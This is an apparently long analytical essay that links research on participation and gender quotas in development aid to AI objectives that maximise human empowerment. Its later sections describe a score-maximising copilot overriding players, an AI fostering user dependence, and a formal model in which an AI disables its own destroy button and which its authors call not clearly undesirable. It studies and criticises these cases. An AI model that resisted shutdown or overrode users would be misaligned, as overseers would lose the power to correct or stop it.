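*Localizing Development* (2013), a World Bank book by the economists Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao, distinguishes *induced* participation, which governments and donors set up through policy, from *organic* participation, which arises when people organise themselves, often against the government. Induced participation depends on officials who must spend a budget by a deadline and report results that their superiors can count. People who organise themselves can wait until they have found a cause and enough allies, and can change course whenever they like.

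GoBifo was plainly induced, because although villagers chose their own projects, the programme required a committee and decided who had to be on it and what counted as evidence that everyone had taken part. Ellerman's claim that people drop what they did only to get aid fits the committees rather well but the buildings badly, although the same money paid for both. A drying floor is useful whether or not a donor is watching, but a village that already has a chief to call meetings may see no reason to keep a committee to do so.

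The trial can't show that organic participation would have lasted longer, because it compared induced participation with no programme. Among villages outside the programme, the share with a development committee barely changed between 2009 and 2016. Villagers may have wanted these committees for their own reasons, but other agencies may have set some of them up. Researchers can't randomly assign a village to organise itself spontaneously, so to compare the two kinds of participation they usually have to compare places that already differed. A village that organised without being asked probably had more trust, or a worse grievance, to begin with.

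### Council seats in Mumbai

Indian law creates a sharper test by reserving some council seats for women and later opening them to men again. In Mumbai, officials drew lots before each election to choose the third of wards that only women could contest. A woman who won one of these wards was an unusually clear case of conferred power, because she owed her seat partly to a rule that kept men off the ballot and would lapse at the next election.

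Bhavnani (2009), in *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, compared wards that had been reserved for women in 1997 with wards that had not. All of them were open to everyone in 2002. According to *Women win more than quotas*, Siasat's newspaper report on the study, women won 21.6 per cent of the formerly reserved wards and 3.7 per cent of the others. It also reports that at least one woman stood in 73 per cent of the formerly reserved wards and 36 per cent of the others.

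Because of the lottery, the two groups of wards should have differed only in whether they had been reserved, so the result is good evidence that the quota had an effect after it lapsed. But the percentages match wins by women in 8 of 37 wards and 3 of 81, so a few different results would have changed the size of the effect considerably. Men still won nearly four in five of the formerly reserved wards. Because ward boundaries were different at other times, Bhavnani could study only one pair of elections and could not tell how long the advantage lasted. Other wards were still reserved in 2002, so the city had not stopped supporting women candidates altogether.

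Bhavnani tentatively suggests that the effect arose because the quota brought in women who could win open contests once they had held office, and because it showed parties that women could win. Both are forms of reputation, which a city council can't take back by changing the rules.

Political parties could still stop a woman from using what she had gained under a quota. Manushi's *Partners in Politics* (2022) describes what happened in 1997 to women councillors whose wards had just been opened to men. The few who wanted to run again in their own wards no longer needed the quota, but they still depended on the men who chose the candidates, and they could not get a party's official nomination. One sitting councillor from the Bharatiya Janata Party ran as a rebel.

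### The same rule in villages

*The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026), a much larger study than the Mumbai one, found almost no lasting effect of quotas in the countryside. It followed more than 25,000 village councils in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh through four elections, focusing on the post of council head, which the law reserves for women in at least a third of villages at a time.

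In Rajasthan, villages where the top post had been reserved for women were no more likely than others to elect a woman at the next open election, and in one of the three pairs of elections they were two or three percentage points less likely. In Uttar Pradesh, past reservation raised women's chances by one to four points, from a base of roughly 15 to 19 per cent. In Mumbai it raised them by about 18 points, and the rural samples were large enough that they would almost certainly have revealed an effect of that size.

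The way reservations were assigned probably explains the negative figure from Rajasthan, although the figure is also consistent with the dependence claim. After 2010 officials stopped drawing lots afresh each time and tended to choose villages that had not yet had a reservation. Villages with and without a past reservation may therefore have differed in other ways. When Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood kept only the districts where the assignment still looked random, the estimate became slightly positive, but there were too few villages to be sure of it.

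Repeating the reservation did not help much either. In Uttar Pradesh, villages reserved at two earlier elections elected no more women than villages reserved only at the latest one. Villages reserved at all three elected more women, by about 12 points. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood distrust this result because the increase was not gradual, and because they found no effect of two reservations in the districts where assignment was most reliable.

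To find out who was actually governing in Rajasthan, researchers telephoned 500 women elected as heads in reserved seats, using numbers the women had given under oath as candidates. Of the 377 calls that were answered, the elected woman picked up 35 and a male relative, usually her husband, picked up 319. When the callers asked for the head herself, the person who had answered nearly always refused to fetch her, and some men said they were the real representative. In open seats, the elected head answered 76 per cent of the time.

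If a husband runs the council, voters learn nothing about how his wife would run it, and she gains little experience. This plausibly explains why the quota's effects did not last after it ended. But most heads in open seats are men, so the comparison is largely between women and men and is weaker evidence about the quota than it seems. The sample of open seats included 42 women who had won without any quota. Someone answered the phone for 32 of them, but only 5 of the women answered it themselves. Relatives apparently still controlled these women even after they had won open contests, though some women may simply avoid calls from strangers.

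The contrast with Mumbai is harder to explain. City households may give women more freedom, and in Jaipur, the capital of Rajasthan, elected women answered about 32 per cent of calls to reserved seats. But the quota worked no better in villages that were closer to a town, had better facilities or had more literate women. Village elections are also officially non-partisan, which would rule out one of Bhavnani's two mechanisms, that parties discover women can win. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

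A reputation also helps little if a politician does not run again. Bhavnani (2016), in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, studied seats in Indian state legislatures reserved for the scheduled castes, the groups once called untouchables. Each district must have a whole number of reserved seats, so rounding gave some districts slightly more than their share. When officials redrew the map, some districts lost a seat for equally arbitrary reasons. Scheduled-caste politicians were no more likely to win where their group had once had the extra seat. Indian incumbents generally win 49 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for newcomers, but the scheduled-caste incumbents often did not stand again. Bhavnani could not tell whether parties had dropped them, voters had been prejudiced or the incumbents had governed badly.

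### Livestock, coaching and ten years of follow-up

Unlike a council seat, which is contested again at the next election, livestock can stay with the household that receives it. *A Multifaceted Program Causes Lasting Progress for the Very Poor*, published in 2015 by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports trials of a programme that gave very poor households assets of this kind. The trials covered about 10,500 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Researchers assigned households at random, and in some countries also assigned whole villages. Households in the programme chose an asset, usually livestock, and received training in how to look after it, regular visits from a coach, a way to save, and several months of cash or food so that they would not have to sell or eat the animal. The support ended after two years, but the households kept their assets.

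All ten kinds of outcome the researchers measured had improved by the end of the programme. A year later, eight were still better than in the comparison group, and the gains in consumption, possessions and food security had hardly shrunk. Women's say in household decisions was one of the two that no longer differed reliably, although many recipients were women. A household can evidently grow richer without changing who decides how to spend the money. The results were worse in Honduras, where many households had chosen chickens and disease killed many of the birds.

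Later studies that followed households beyond the first year found different results. Banerjee, Duflo and Garima Sharma followed the Indian households, in West Bengal, for ten years and reported in 2021 that the effects on income and consumption had grown until the seventh year and were still there in the tenth. By then, much of the advantage came from better-paid work, often in other places, rather than from the animals. In Ethiopia, Nathan Barker and colleagues found that the effects had faded by the seventh year.

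These trials are the closest thing to a test of Ellerman's prediction that generous help makes people idle, and they are evidence against it for this kind of help. Households kept earning more from their own work after the coach stopped coming. But unlike the promise to top up every harvest, the programme did not reduce its support as a family prospered, and everyone knew the support would last two years.

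Researchers could not tell from the six-country trials which part of the package mattered, because the households got all of it. In Ghana, they also gave some households only the animals and others only a savings account. Neither produced the lasting gains of the full programme. Owning the animals was apparently not enough by itself, at least for people who could not afford to hold on to them or had never kept goats.

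### The same money with a different message

The coaches brought money, advice and company, and they also conveyed, directly or not, what kind of people they thought the recipients were. Catherine Thomas and colleagues tested the effect of that message separately in *Toward a Science of Delivering Aid with Dignity* (2020). They gave 565 people in poor settlements in Nairobi the same small sum of cash and randomly assigned each person one of three descriptions of it: relief from poverty, help for individuals to pursue their own goals, or help for people to support their families and communities. Recipients then chose between videos that taught business skills and videos for entertainment.

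Both empowering descriptions made people more confident in what they could achieve. Only the community description clearly led more of them to choose the business videos, and it also reduced the shame of taking aid. This bears on the part of the dependence claim about motive. Everybody got the same amount, so the cash alone can't have determined how much people wanted to build their skills.

The study did not follow anyone after the support ended, though. It measured people's choices on the spot, and someone who chooses to watch a video about business may never run one. It also lacked a group that received no cash, so we don't know whether the relief message discouraged people or the community message encouraged them. We also can't attribute the effect to the word "empowerment", because the individual message used the idea too.

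### Sorting the results

Schulz's visits and the reserved council seats in India bear most directly on the revocability claim, because in both cases a giver withdrew something that people wanted to keep. A woman whose ward opened to men immediately lost her protection from competition, and in most wards a man took the seat. However, none of these givers withdrew help to punish anyone. The visits and the coaching ended on schedule, and the wards opened by lot or rotation. These studies therefore don't show how people behave when a giver could withdraw help at any moment out of displeasure, which was the main worry about Marta's landowner.

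This evidence mostly counts against the dependence claim. The studies of the vouchers in Sierra Leone and of the asset programmes are the best tests, because they compared people who had received help with similar people who had not. They did not find that the help had left people less able to manage. The steep decline among Schulz's residents comes closest to supporting the claim, but the groups were tiny. Most of the help in these studies was also limited in time, so the results are compatible with the view that twenty years of relief weakens a district.

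Effects tended to last where people kept something they had gained. Villages kept their buildings, and households kept their livestock or what they earned from it. Families in West Bengal had learned to take up better work, and some women in Mumbai had a record that voters and parties knew about. Effects were weak or short-lived where control stayed with someone else, such as the chief who ran the village, the relatives who answered the phone, or the party that chose candidates.

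This pattern is an inference across studies that have little else in common, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The studies measure different outcomes, from trust in Sierra Leonean villages to ward election results in Mumbai. The pattern also has exceptions, since ownership without coaching failed in Ghana and the effects of the full package faded in Ethiopia. Buildings may look more durable than confidence partly because inspectors can count them. A proper test would vary one feature at a time. For instance, it could give some village committees legal title to what they build, leave others under the chief, and check what each could still do without help well after the last payment.

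## AI objectives that aim to increase human power

Some AI researchers want machines to help people by giving them more options instead of working out what they want. Similarly, a donor who lets a village choose its own project doesn't need to know whether the people there would rather have a well or a road. To design such an AI system, researchers have to express the user's power as a number that a computer can increase.

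### Helping without guessing the goal

Most earlier designs tried to infer the person's goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced a mathematical model of this in 2016, called an *assistance game*. A machine and a person share an aim, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it by watching her. The machine can infer the wrong goal if she acts less sensibly than it assumes, or if her real goal is missing from its list of candidates.

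*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that operates several doors. The robot guesses that a person is heading for room B when she wants room C, and opens the wrong door. A robot that tried to give her more places to go would open the doors to both rooms. Opening a door too small for her, or a second door to room C, would give her nowhere new to go.

They also imagine someone in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the far end, or clear a path and let her walk. Clearing the path is closer to what Ellerman calls indirect help, and it helps her even if she has not yet decided where to go.

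### Measuring influence in bits

Most of this work starts from *channel-capacity empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, borrowing the idea from communication theory. A person's action is treated as a message sent, and the later state of the world as the message received. The *mutual information* between the two measures, in bits, how much the later state reveals about the action. One bit settles one yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.

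Suppose a woman stands at a crossroads where four roads lead to four different towns. If she picks a road at random, anyone who later finds her in one of the towns knows which of four equally likely roads she took. Two yes-or-no questions would have settled that, so the result carries 2 bits. If all four roads led to the same town, finding her there would reveal nothing, and she would have 0 bits. The general formula for a person in state s is:

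E(s) = max over p of I(A; S′)

A is her action or series of actions, and S′ is the resulting state of the world. I is the mutual information between them, and p is the probabilities with which she picks each action. The researcher considers every possible p and keeps the one that gives the most information. These probabilities are used only in the calculation, and nobody has to act according to them. When each action has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

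Unreliable actions add less empowerment. A switch with two settings gives her 1 bit if it always works, but only about 0.53 bits if it does the opposite of what she chose one time in ten. The measure doesn't depend on how good or bad the states are, so four bleak towns give her as much empowerment as four pleasant ones.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a high score. They added the empowerment of the person being helped to the score. In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks but could not see which square she wanted to reach.

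When the person was boxed in at the centre, an assistant that inferred her goal from a list of two squares always freed her if the right square was on the list, and she needed 2.6 steps on average. She reached her goal in only 55 per cent of trials when the right square was missing from the list, and in 50 per cent when the assistant had to consider every square on the grid. When the assistant failed, it had pushed a block onto the square she wanted. She then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them made any more progress. The empowerment assistant freed her every time, but she needed 4.8 steps, so inferring the goal is the better method when the list is short and correct.

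Channel capacity was too slow to compute for a test with real people, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot could change their commands but did not know where the flags were. At each moment the program simulated ten random continuations and measured the spread of the craft's final positions. A wider spread earned the copilot a bonus, on top of its score for landing successfully. Players landed 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one that had no bonus.

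The gain came largely from a slower, steadier craft. But the bonus measured where the craft could go with two parties steering it, not how much the player's own commands mattered. Players commented that the steadiness took away some of their control of the side thrusters. They still rated their control higher with the bonus (4.7 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

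A bigger bonus made the copilot override the player, whose only goal was to land, and hover instead. Landing uses up the craft's options, so a copilot that gets most of its score from options has little reason to allow it.

### From possible influence to actual influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces channel capacity with a measure called *effective empowerment*. Channel capacity is the most influence a person's actions could have, whereas effective empowerment is the influence they do have, given how she and the assistant actually behave. The measure sums this influence over time, giving later moments less weight. If the woman at the crossroads takes all four roads equally often, she still has 2 bits. If she takes only two, equally often, she has 1 bit, and if she takes the same road every day she has none, however many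 roads are open.

This makes the quantity much easier to estimate, because an assistant can learn it from observed behaviour. Myers and colleagues trained one network to predict later states from the current state and both parties' actions, and another to predict them without knowing the person's action. The difference between the two predictions shows how much her action mattered. The drawback is that someone with settled habits looks powerless by this measure.

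Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. The proof assumes that people's possible aims are spread evenly over all states, that every state stays within reach, and that the distant future counts for almost as much as the present. Under those conditions, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of success averaged over all possible aims, but it guarantees nothing about a particular person's aim. They give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. An assistant that protected those options would be working against the family's wishes.

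All of the tests used simulated people. On the block puzzle, the 2020 method did as well as the new one when there were two blocks, but with more blocks it did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Another test used Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen, and paired the assistant with a program trained by imitation to play the cook. In a cramped kitchen, the new assistant averaged 91 points and a random one averaged 69. An assistant that inferred the cook's aim averaged 39 and the 2020 method averaged 5, so both did worse than moving at random.

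In another kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. Finishing the fuller pot might have been quicker, but following the cook's lead gave the cook's choice more effect.

### Writing only what is predictable

A year later, some of the same researchers applied the idea to language models, which write text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) address a common complaint about coding assistants: a programmer accepts a long block of suggested code, then spends time fixing the part that rests on a wrong assumption. They wanted an assistant that would stop before making such an assumption.

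They cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how probable the actual continuation was, first for one token, then for two, and so on. They then train the assistant to write the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold, and stop there. For example, if a programmer has typed half of the standard line that opens a file, almost anyone could finish it. Nobody can tell from that line what she will do with the file's contents, so the assistant should complete the line and leave the rest to her.

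This relates to empowerment because a choice's influence on later text cannot exceed the uncertainty about the choice. When a token is easy to predict, the programmer gives up very little control by letting the assistant type it. But a choice can be uncertain without having much influence. A variable's name may be hard to predict and yet make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant will also leave some trivial choices to the programmer.

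The more serious difficulty is that the model can give a choice a high probability when it is wrong for this programmer. If most people sort customer lists by name, someone who wants theirs sorted by date has to notice the suggestion and reject it. The threshold also matters a great deal. In the study with real programmers, Ellis and colleagues allowed stretches with a probability as low as one in sixteen. That is less permissive than it sounds, since a stretch of ten tokens that are each 76 per cent likely has about that probability, but it still lets the assistant guess wrong fairly often.

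The training set covered 4,138 programming-contest problems. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the solutions, although Ellis and colleagues describe the method as learning from text written by people. The same model then simulated the programmer in a test on 554 new problems. The method beat the alternatives with all three assistants trained, and with one it more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. The assistants had an advantage because they had learned from solutions written by the same model they were helping. However, the method also solved more problems than the baselines when a different model simulated the programmer.

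Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen of the 18 preferred the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted fewer characters from those they accepted. Eleven of the 18 found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

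The trained assistant also interrupted people less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People may have preferred it partly because it was quieter, which a programmer could get by changing a setting. These results also concern what people liked and accepted, not whether they solved more problems.

Still, the design comes closer than the lunar copilot to leaving decisions with the person. In Mill's terms, the assistant replaces some of the programmer's labour but is designed not to replace her prudence.

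### Counting the goals a person can reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) argues that influence over the world is the wrong thing to measure, because people usually want power so that they can get something, and channel capacity, which measures influence, has no clear meaning in terms of getting what they want. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham proposed *goal-attainment power*, which measures how many different goals a person could achieve and how reliably.

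They define a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the village has a working well. For each possible goal g, the capability C is the chance that the person reaches g if she tries to, with a small deduction for each step of delay. C is 1 if the goal is already met and 0 if she can never reach it. Otherwise it is:

C(now) = γ × the average of C(next)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes the deduction for delay. The average weights each possible next state by its probability, which depends on how the person acts when she has this goal, how other people behave and what the AI does. A person's score can therefore depend partly on help that the AI might later stop giving.

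Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all the person's possible goals:

I = log₂ (sum over all goals of C^ζ)

The sum includes every possible goal, whether or not the person currently has it. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives reliable goals more weight than doubtful ones, and the logarithm converts the result into bits. If we ignore delay, a village committee that could certainly get a well, a road, a school or a clinic, whichever it pursued, has a C of 1 for each. The sum is 4, so the committee has 2 bits, the same as the woman at the crossroads.

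Suppose instead that the committee has an even chance of getting any project it pursues. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, each of the four projects contributes a quarter, so the sum is 1 and the committee has 0 bits. If ζ were 1, it would have 1 bit, as much as a committee that could be certain of getting either of two projects. Heitzig and Potham think a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses, and their axioms reflect this. They also require that a person's power in two unrelated matters add up, which is why the measure uses a logarithm. Someone with four possible outcomes in one matter and eight in another has 32 combinations, which is 5 bits, or 2 plus 3.

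Heitzig and Potham also object that channel capacity ignores human error, so a machine that maximised it would offer people as many options as possible. In their model of error, a person who picks what she wants from a menu of four 87 per cent of the time succeeds 53 per cent of the time with 19 items and 17 per cent of the time with 100. With ζ at 2, her power is 1.6 bits with four items, 2.4 with 19 and 1.5 with 100, so an AI maximising her power would offer her about 19.

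This is better than offering everything, but she would still pick the wrong item from the recommended menu almost half the time. If ζ were 3, the AI would offer about ten items and she would be right about 70 per cent of the time. The exponent sets how many mistakes someone should accept for the sake of more choice, and different people would set it differently.

The model also gives an AI a reason to check an order before acting on it. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and each step of delay lowers her capability by 1 per cent. One request for confirmation raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly because of the extra delay. According to Heitzig and Potham, a machine that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask even once.

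An AI of this kind needs a list of everything a person might want and a good model of how she would act on each goal, but it does not have to know which goals she has. The contents of the list matter because every goal counts equally. A village that could paint its pump in any of 64 colours would get 6 bits of power from that choice alone, three times as many as from choosing between a well, road, school or clinic. Whoever draws up the list can leave out the colours, but only by judging what matters to the villagers. Heitzig and Potham hope to take the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. They also suggest giving more weight to goals the AI has reason to think a person has, which would bring back some of the guessing about what she wants.

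When several people are involved, the method combines their individual power scores so that those with the least power count most, then adds up the results over time. The AI is more likely to pick actions that raise this total, but it does not always pick the best one. The method's designers chose this because they expect any such measure to miss something important about power. Their results are proofs and toy examples, and they call for independent critics to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

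### What two AI companies ask of their models

The companies that make widely used AI assistants have also written about human agency, but in prose. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models and which it uses in training. In the post that introduced it, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic said that when aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. This protects people's power to correct the system, which is different from increasing what an individual user can do.

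OpenAI addresses the user's power more directly in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026, organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

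*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want, because it substitutes its own judgment for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have already made. Freire would have called this substitution of judgment "prescription".

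OpenAI's approach nevertheless differs fundamentally from the mathematical ones. The revised Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, so a model has to infer what people are trying to do, which Du and colleagues wanted to avoid. Inference is more reasonable for an assistant that can ask questions and read a conversation, because it has far more information than one watching a figure on a grid, although it can still misunderstand someone.

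The written aims are also not quantities that a system maximises. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, says that models should not autonomously pursue a related aim, benefiting humanity, which is the company's goal. They should instead follow the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. If human agency works the same way, it guides how a model carries out a request but does not direct it to increase people's power wherever it can.

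An objective written as a formula can fail differently from one written in words. The lunar copilot hovered because hovering scored well, whereas a sensible reading of OpenAI's definition of agency would not lead a model to stop a pilot from landing. But Heitzig and Potham's formula does specify how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. When OpenAI's five values conflict, a model has to judge each case without a number to show whether it judged well.

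Whatever the written aims, training also uses some kind of score. If that score includes users' immediate approval, a model can learn to please people in ways that leave them less able to decide for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, raises this danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their models may fall short of their written aims. Anthropic says so in the preface to its constitution, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec.

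## Revocability and dependence inside those objectives

Like a score based on approval, the power measures described above can leave people less capable, because they count what a person can do with the AI's help and ignore what she could do alone. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power measures how many goals a person could reach and how reliably, and the chance of reaching each goal depends on what the AI will do at every later step. Conferred power therefore counts in full for as long as the AI expects to keep helping. If an AI is certain to go on opening a village's irrigation gates, for example, a farmer who has forgotten how to open them scores as highly as one who remembers.

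This follows from Heitzig and Potham's first requirement for the measure, that a person's capability may depend only on how probable each course of events is. Who brings about a result, or whether they could stop at will, matters only if it changes the probabilities. The measure therefore fits Carter and Kramer's view of the kindly master rather than Pettit's.

The measure captures some of what worried Marta, the farmer who used a landowner's field with his permission. If an AI would cut off her water for voting against the AI's owner, her score would be lower even if she never voted that way.

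### Two treasurers and an AI that might stop

Ama and Efua are village treasurers who use an AI for accounts, letters and dealings with contractors. With its help, each is sure of reaching any of 16 goals, so each has 4 bits of power. Ama has kept up her old skills and could still reach two goals without the AI, so she would have 1 bit. Efua has let her skills lapse and could reach only one, so she would have 0 bits.

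For one person in a single period, with every adjustable weight set to 1, Heitzig and Potham's long-term score simplifies to:

L = −log₂ (average of 2^(−I))

I is the person's power in bits, and the average weights each possible future by its probability. The term 2^(−I) is large when power is low, so a future in which someone has little power sharply lowers the score.

If the AI assumes that nobody will ever withdraw it, Ama and Efua both score 4. If it expects a 10 per cent chance of withdrawal, their scores differ:

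Ama: 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.10625, so L ≈ 3.23

Efua: 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15625, so L ≈ 2.68

The objective therefore rewards the AI for preserving Ama's skills only if the AI allows for its own absence and the chance of that absence is high enough. Suppose the AI could take over all of Ama's work and double her goals to 32, but she would then lose her skills and be no better off than Efua without the AI. At a 10 per cent chance of withdrawal, taking over would lower her score from 3.23 to 2.96. At 1 per cent, it would raise her score from 3.90 to 4.61. The two options score the same at a chance of one in 17, or about 6 per cent, and below that the AI does better by making her dependent.

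The AI also needs a realistic model of how skills fade. If it assumes that Ama will still remember how to balance the books after ten years without practice, it will see no harm in balancing them for her, no matter how likely its own withdrawal is.

Even with a good model, the formula treats her skills as insurance. Ama may simply like keeping the accounts herself, but this affects her score only if someone has put "Ama does the accounts herself" on the list of possible goals. People who accept the self-generation claim would want that kind of goal on every list.

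### Planning for the AI's own failure

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their basic objective does not deal with dependence, and they suggest making the AI assume that it may at some point start acting at random or even minimising people's power. In an appendix they sketch two ways to build in such a hedge.

One is to assume a fixed chance, at each step, that the AI will stop working and do nothing, either temporarily or permanently. They say this chance should be higher than the rate at which the AI discounts the future. If the AI gives each step 1 per cent less weight than the one before, it should expect a chance of failure above 1 per cent per step. Otherwise it would expect most failures to happen so far ahead that it would hardly care about them. They think this should keep the AI from making people depend too much on its presence.

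The other is to assume a small chance that the AI becomes permanently corrupt and from then on tries to reduce the power it was built to increase. This is closer to the worry about domination. A helpful AI does no harm by holding every password in the village, but if it expects that a hostile successor might inherit them, it has a reason to leave them with the villagers.

Both hedges have drawbacks. At an assumed 10 per cent chance of failure, the AI would refuse to double Ama's goals even if it would run reliably for decades. Heitzig and Potham did not test either hedge. They give a minimum rate for the first, but no other method for choosing the rates.

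The assumption that the chance of withdrawal is fixed matters a good deal. Suppose the AI could either teach Efua what Ama knows or make its own withdrawal impossible. Teaching her would raise her score from 2.68 to 3.23, while making withdrawal impossible would raise it to 4, more than twice the gain. The AI would gain less by making its withdrawal from Ama impossible, because she has less to lose. If programmers give the AI's model a failure rate that the AI cannot change, teaching is the only way it can protect Efua from that failure. But the AI may be able to influence real threats to its existence, such as a user with an off switch.

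### Promises that bind the AI

An AI could also make its help harder to revoke by promising to continue. Heitzig and Potham prove that an AI maximising their score would, under certain conditions, choose to bind itself. They assume that the AI can make a promise it cannot break, always takes the highest-scoring action, and deals with one perfectly rational person, who believes its promises but does not otherwise know what it will do. The AI then scores at least as well, and usually better, by promising at the start to do exactly what it would have done anyway.

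The promise helps because she can plan around it. If the AI that runs the irrigation gates promises to open them every Tuesday, a farmer can plant a crop that needs water every week. Without the promise, she might plant something hardier and less profitable, even though the AI would have opened the gates every Tuesday anyway. Inés could plant walnut trees on her own land for the same reason.

But Inés could go to court to defend her title, whereas the proof assumes that the AI's promise is binding. In practice, a company that can rewrite the AI's software could probably release it from the promise. The AI also chooses the terms, committing itself to whichever policy scores best, even if that policy includes preventing anyone from switching it off.

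Heitzig and Potham also describe a version in which the person has more say. The AI labels several buttons, each with a policy it offers to follow, and she binds it to that policy by pressing the button. It would choose labels that together served the widest range of her possible goals. Like villagers who pick a project from a development agency's menu, she makes a real choice, but from options somebody else drew up.

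### The pause button and the destroy button

AI safety researchers have long asked whether a capable AI would let people turn it off. Heitzig and Potham answer that their AI would usually let people pause it but not destroy it.

In their model, one person has y bits of power while the AI is active and only x bits while it is not. The AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The person can undo a pause, but destruction is permanent. Pausing and destroying the AI also count among her possible goals, so each working button adds 1 bit to her power. The AI assumes she will use a working pause button with fixed probability p and a working destroy button with fixed probability q.

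A working button thus gives her an extra choice, but she may use it and lose the AI's help. The extra choice is often worth the temporary loss from a pause, but destroying the AI makes the loss permanent. Heitzig and Potham find that for most parameter values the AI disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button on unless p, q or the gap between y and x is too large. In a simulation with y at 100 bits and x at 90, it allowed pausing as long as p was below about one in 11.

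The proof behind that figure uses a power of x and y where the paper's general formula has an exponential, which makes the AI look more tolerant than it should. With the general formula and weights of 1, the limit in the same case is about one in 1,000. The treasurers, who have much less to lose, would do better. If the AI discounted each step by 1 per cent, it would leave Ama's pause button on if p was below about 14 per cent, and Efua's if p was below about 7 per cent. Even if neither of them ever paused it, it would leave Ama's destroy button on only if it put q below about one in 3,000 per step, and Efua's only if it put q below about one in 6,000.

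So the AI would let people keep a destroy button that they were almost certain not to press. People would also have less control over the AI as they came to rely on it more. Even the pause button is conferred power, because the AI can disable it when it expects people to use it too much.

A village's hired manager could reason the same way. Suppose the villagers vote to dismiss him, and he locks himself in the pump house and tells them, truthfully, that without him they will have no water within a week. He may sincerely care about the water. But they depend on him partly because he never taught anyone else to run the pump, and the less he teaches, the stronger his argument. Heitzig and Potham say such behaviour in an AI is not clearly undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's total power as the measure defines it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term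 Human Power* (2025), a forerunner of their paper, took the same view.

This argument has some merit, because nobody wants one tired official to be able to cut off a district's water permanently by pressing the wrong button. But the AI could guard against mistakes by asking for confirmation, as it does with other orders, or by requiring a second person to agree. If it disables the button, it also overrules people who have thought carefully and want to get rid of the AI.

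The model also leaves out the main reasons for wanting a destroy button. In it, the person always has more power with the AI than without it, nobody can replace a destroyed AI with a better one, and the AI learns nothing from the fact that she wants to press the button. Real users might want to shut an AI down because they noticed a fault that it could not detect in itself. The assumption that it may become corrupt would give the AI a reason to keep the button working. But a corrupt AI could switch the button off, so the button would have to be built so that no later version of the AI could disable it. Heitzig and Potham do not work out how this assumption and the destroy button fit together.

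### People the AI is not helping

The AI is at least trying to increase Ama's and Efua's power. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to somebody else in the same space. They simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. In each grid, a user and a bystander tried to reach their own goals while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The assistant's reward did not depend on whether it helped or hindered the bystander.

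They measured how much the bystander's moves influenced the state of the grid three steps later. If this influence was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random, they said the assistant had disempowered the bystander. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each, and trained each kind either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

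| What the assistant could do | Layouts where it disempowered the bystander: trained on empowerment | Trained on goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

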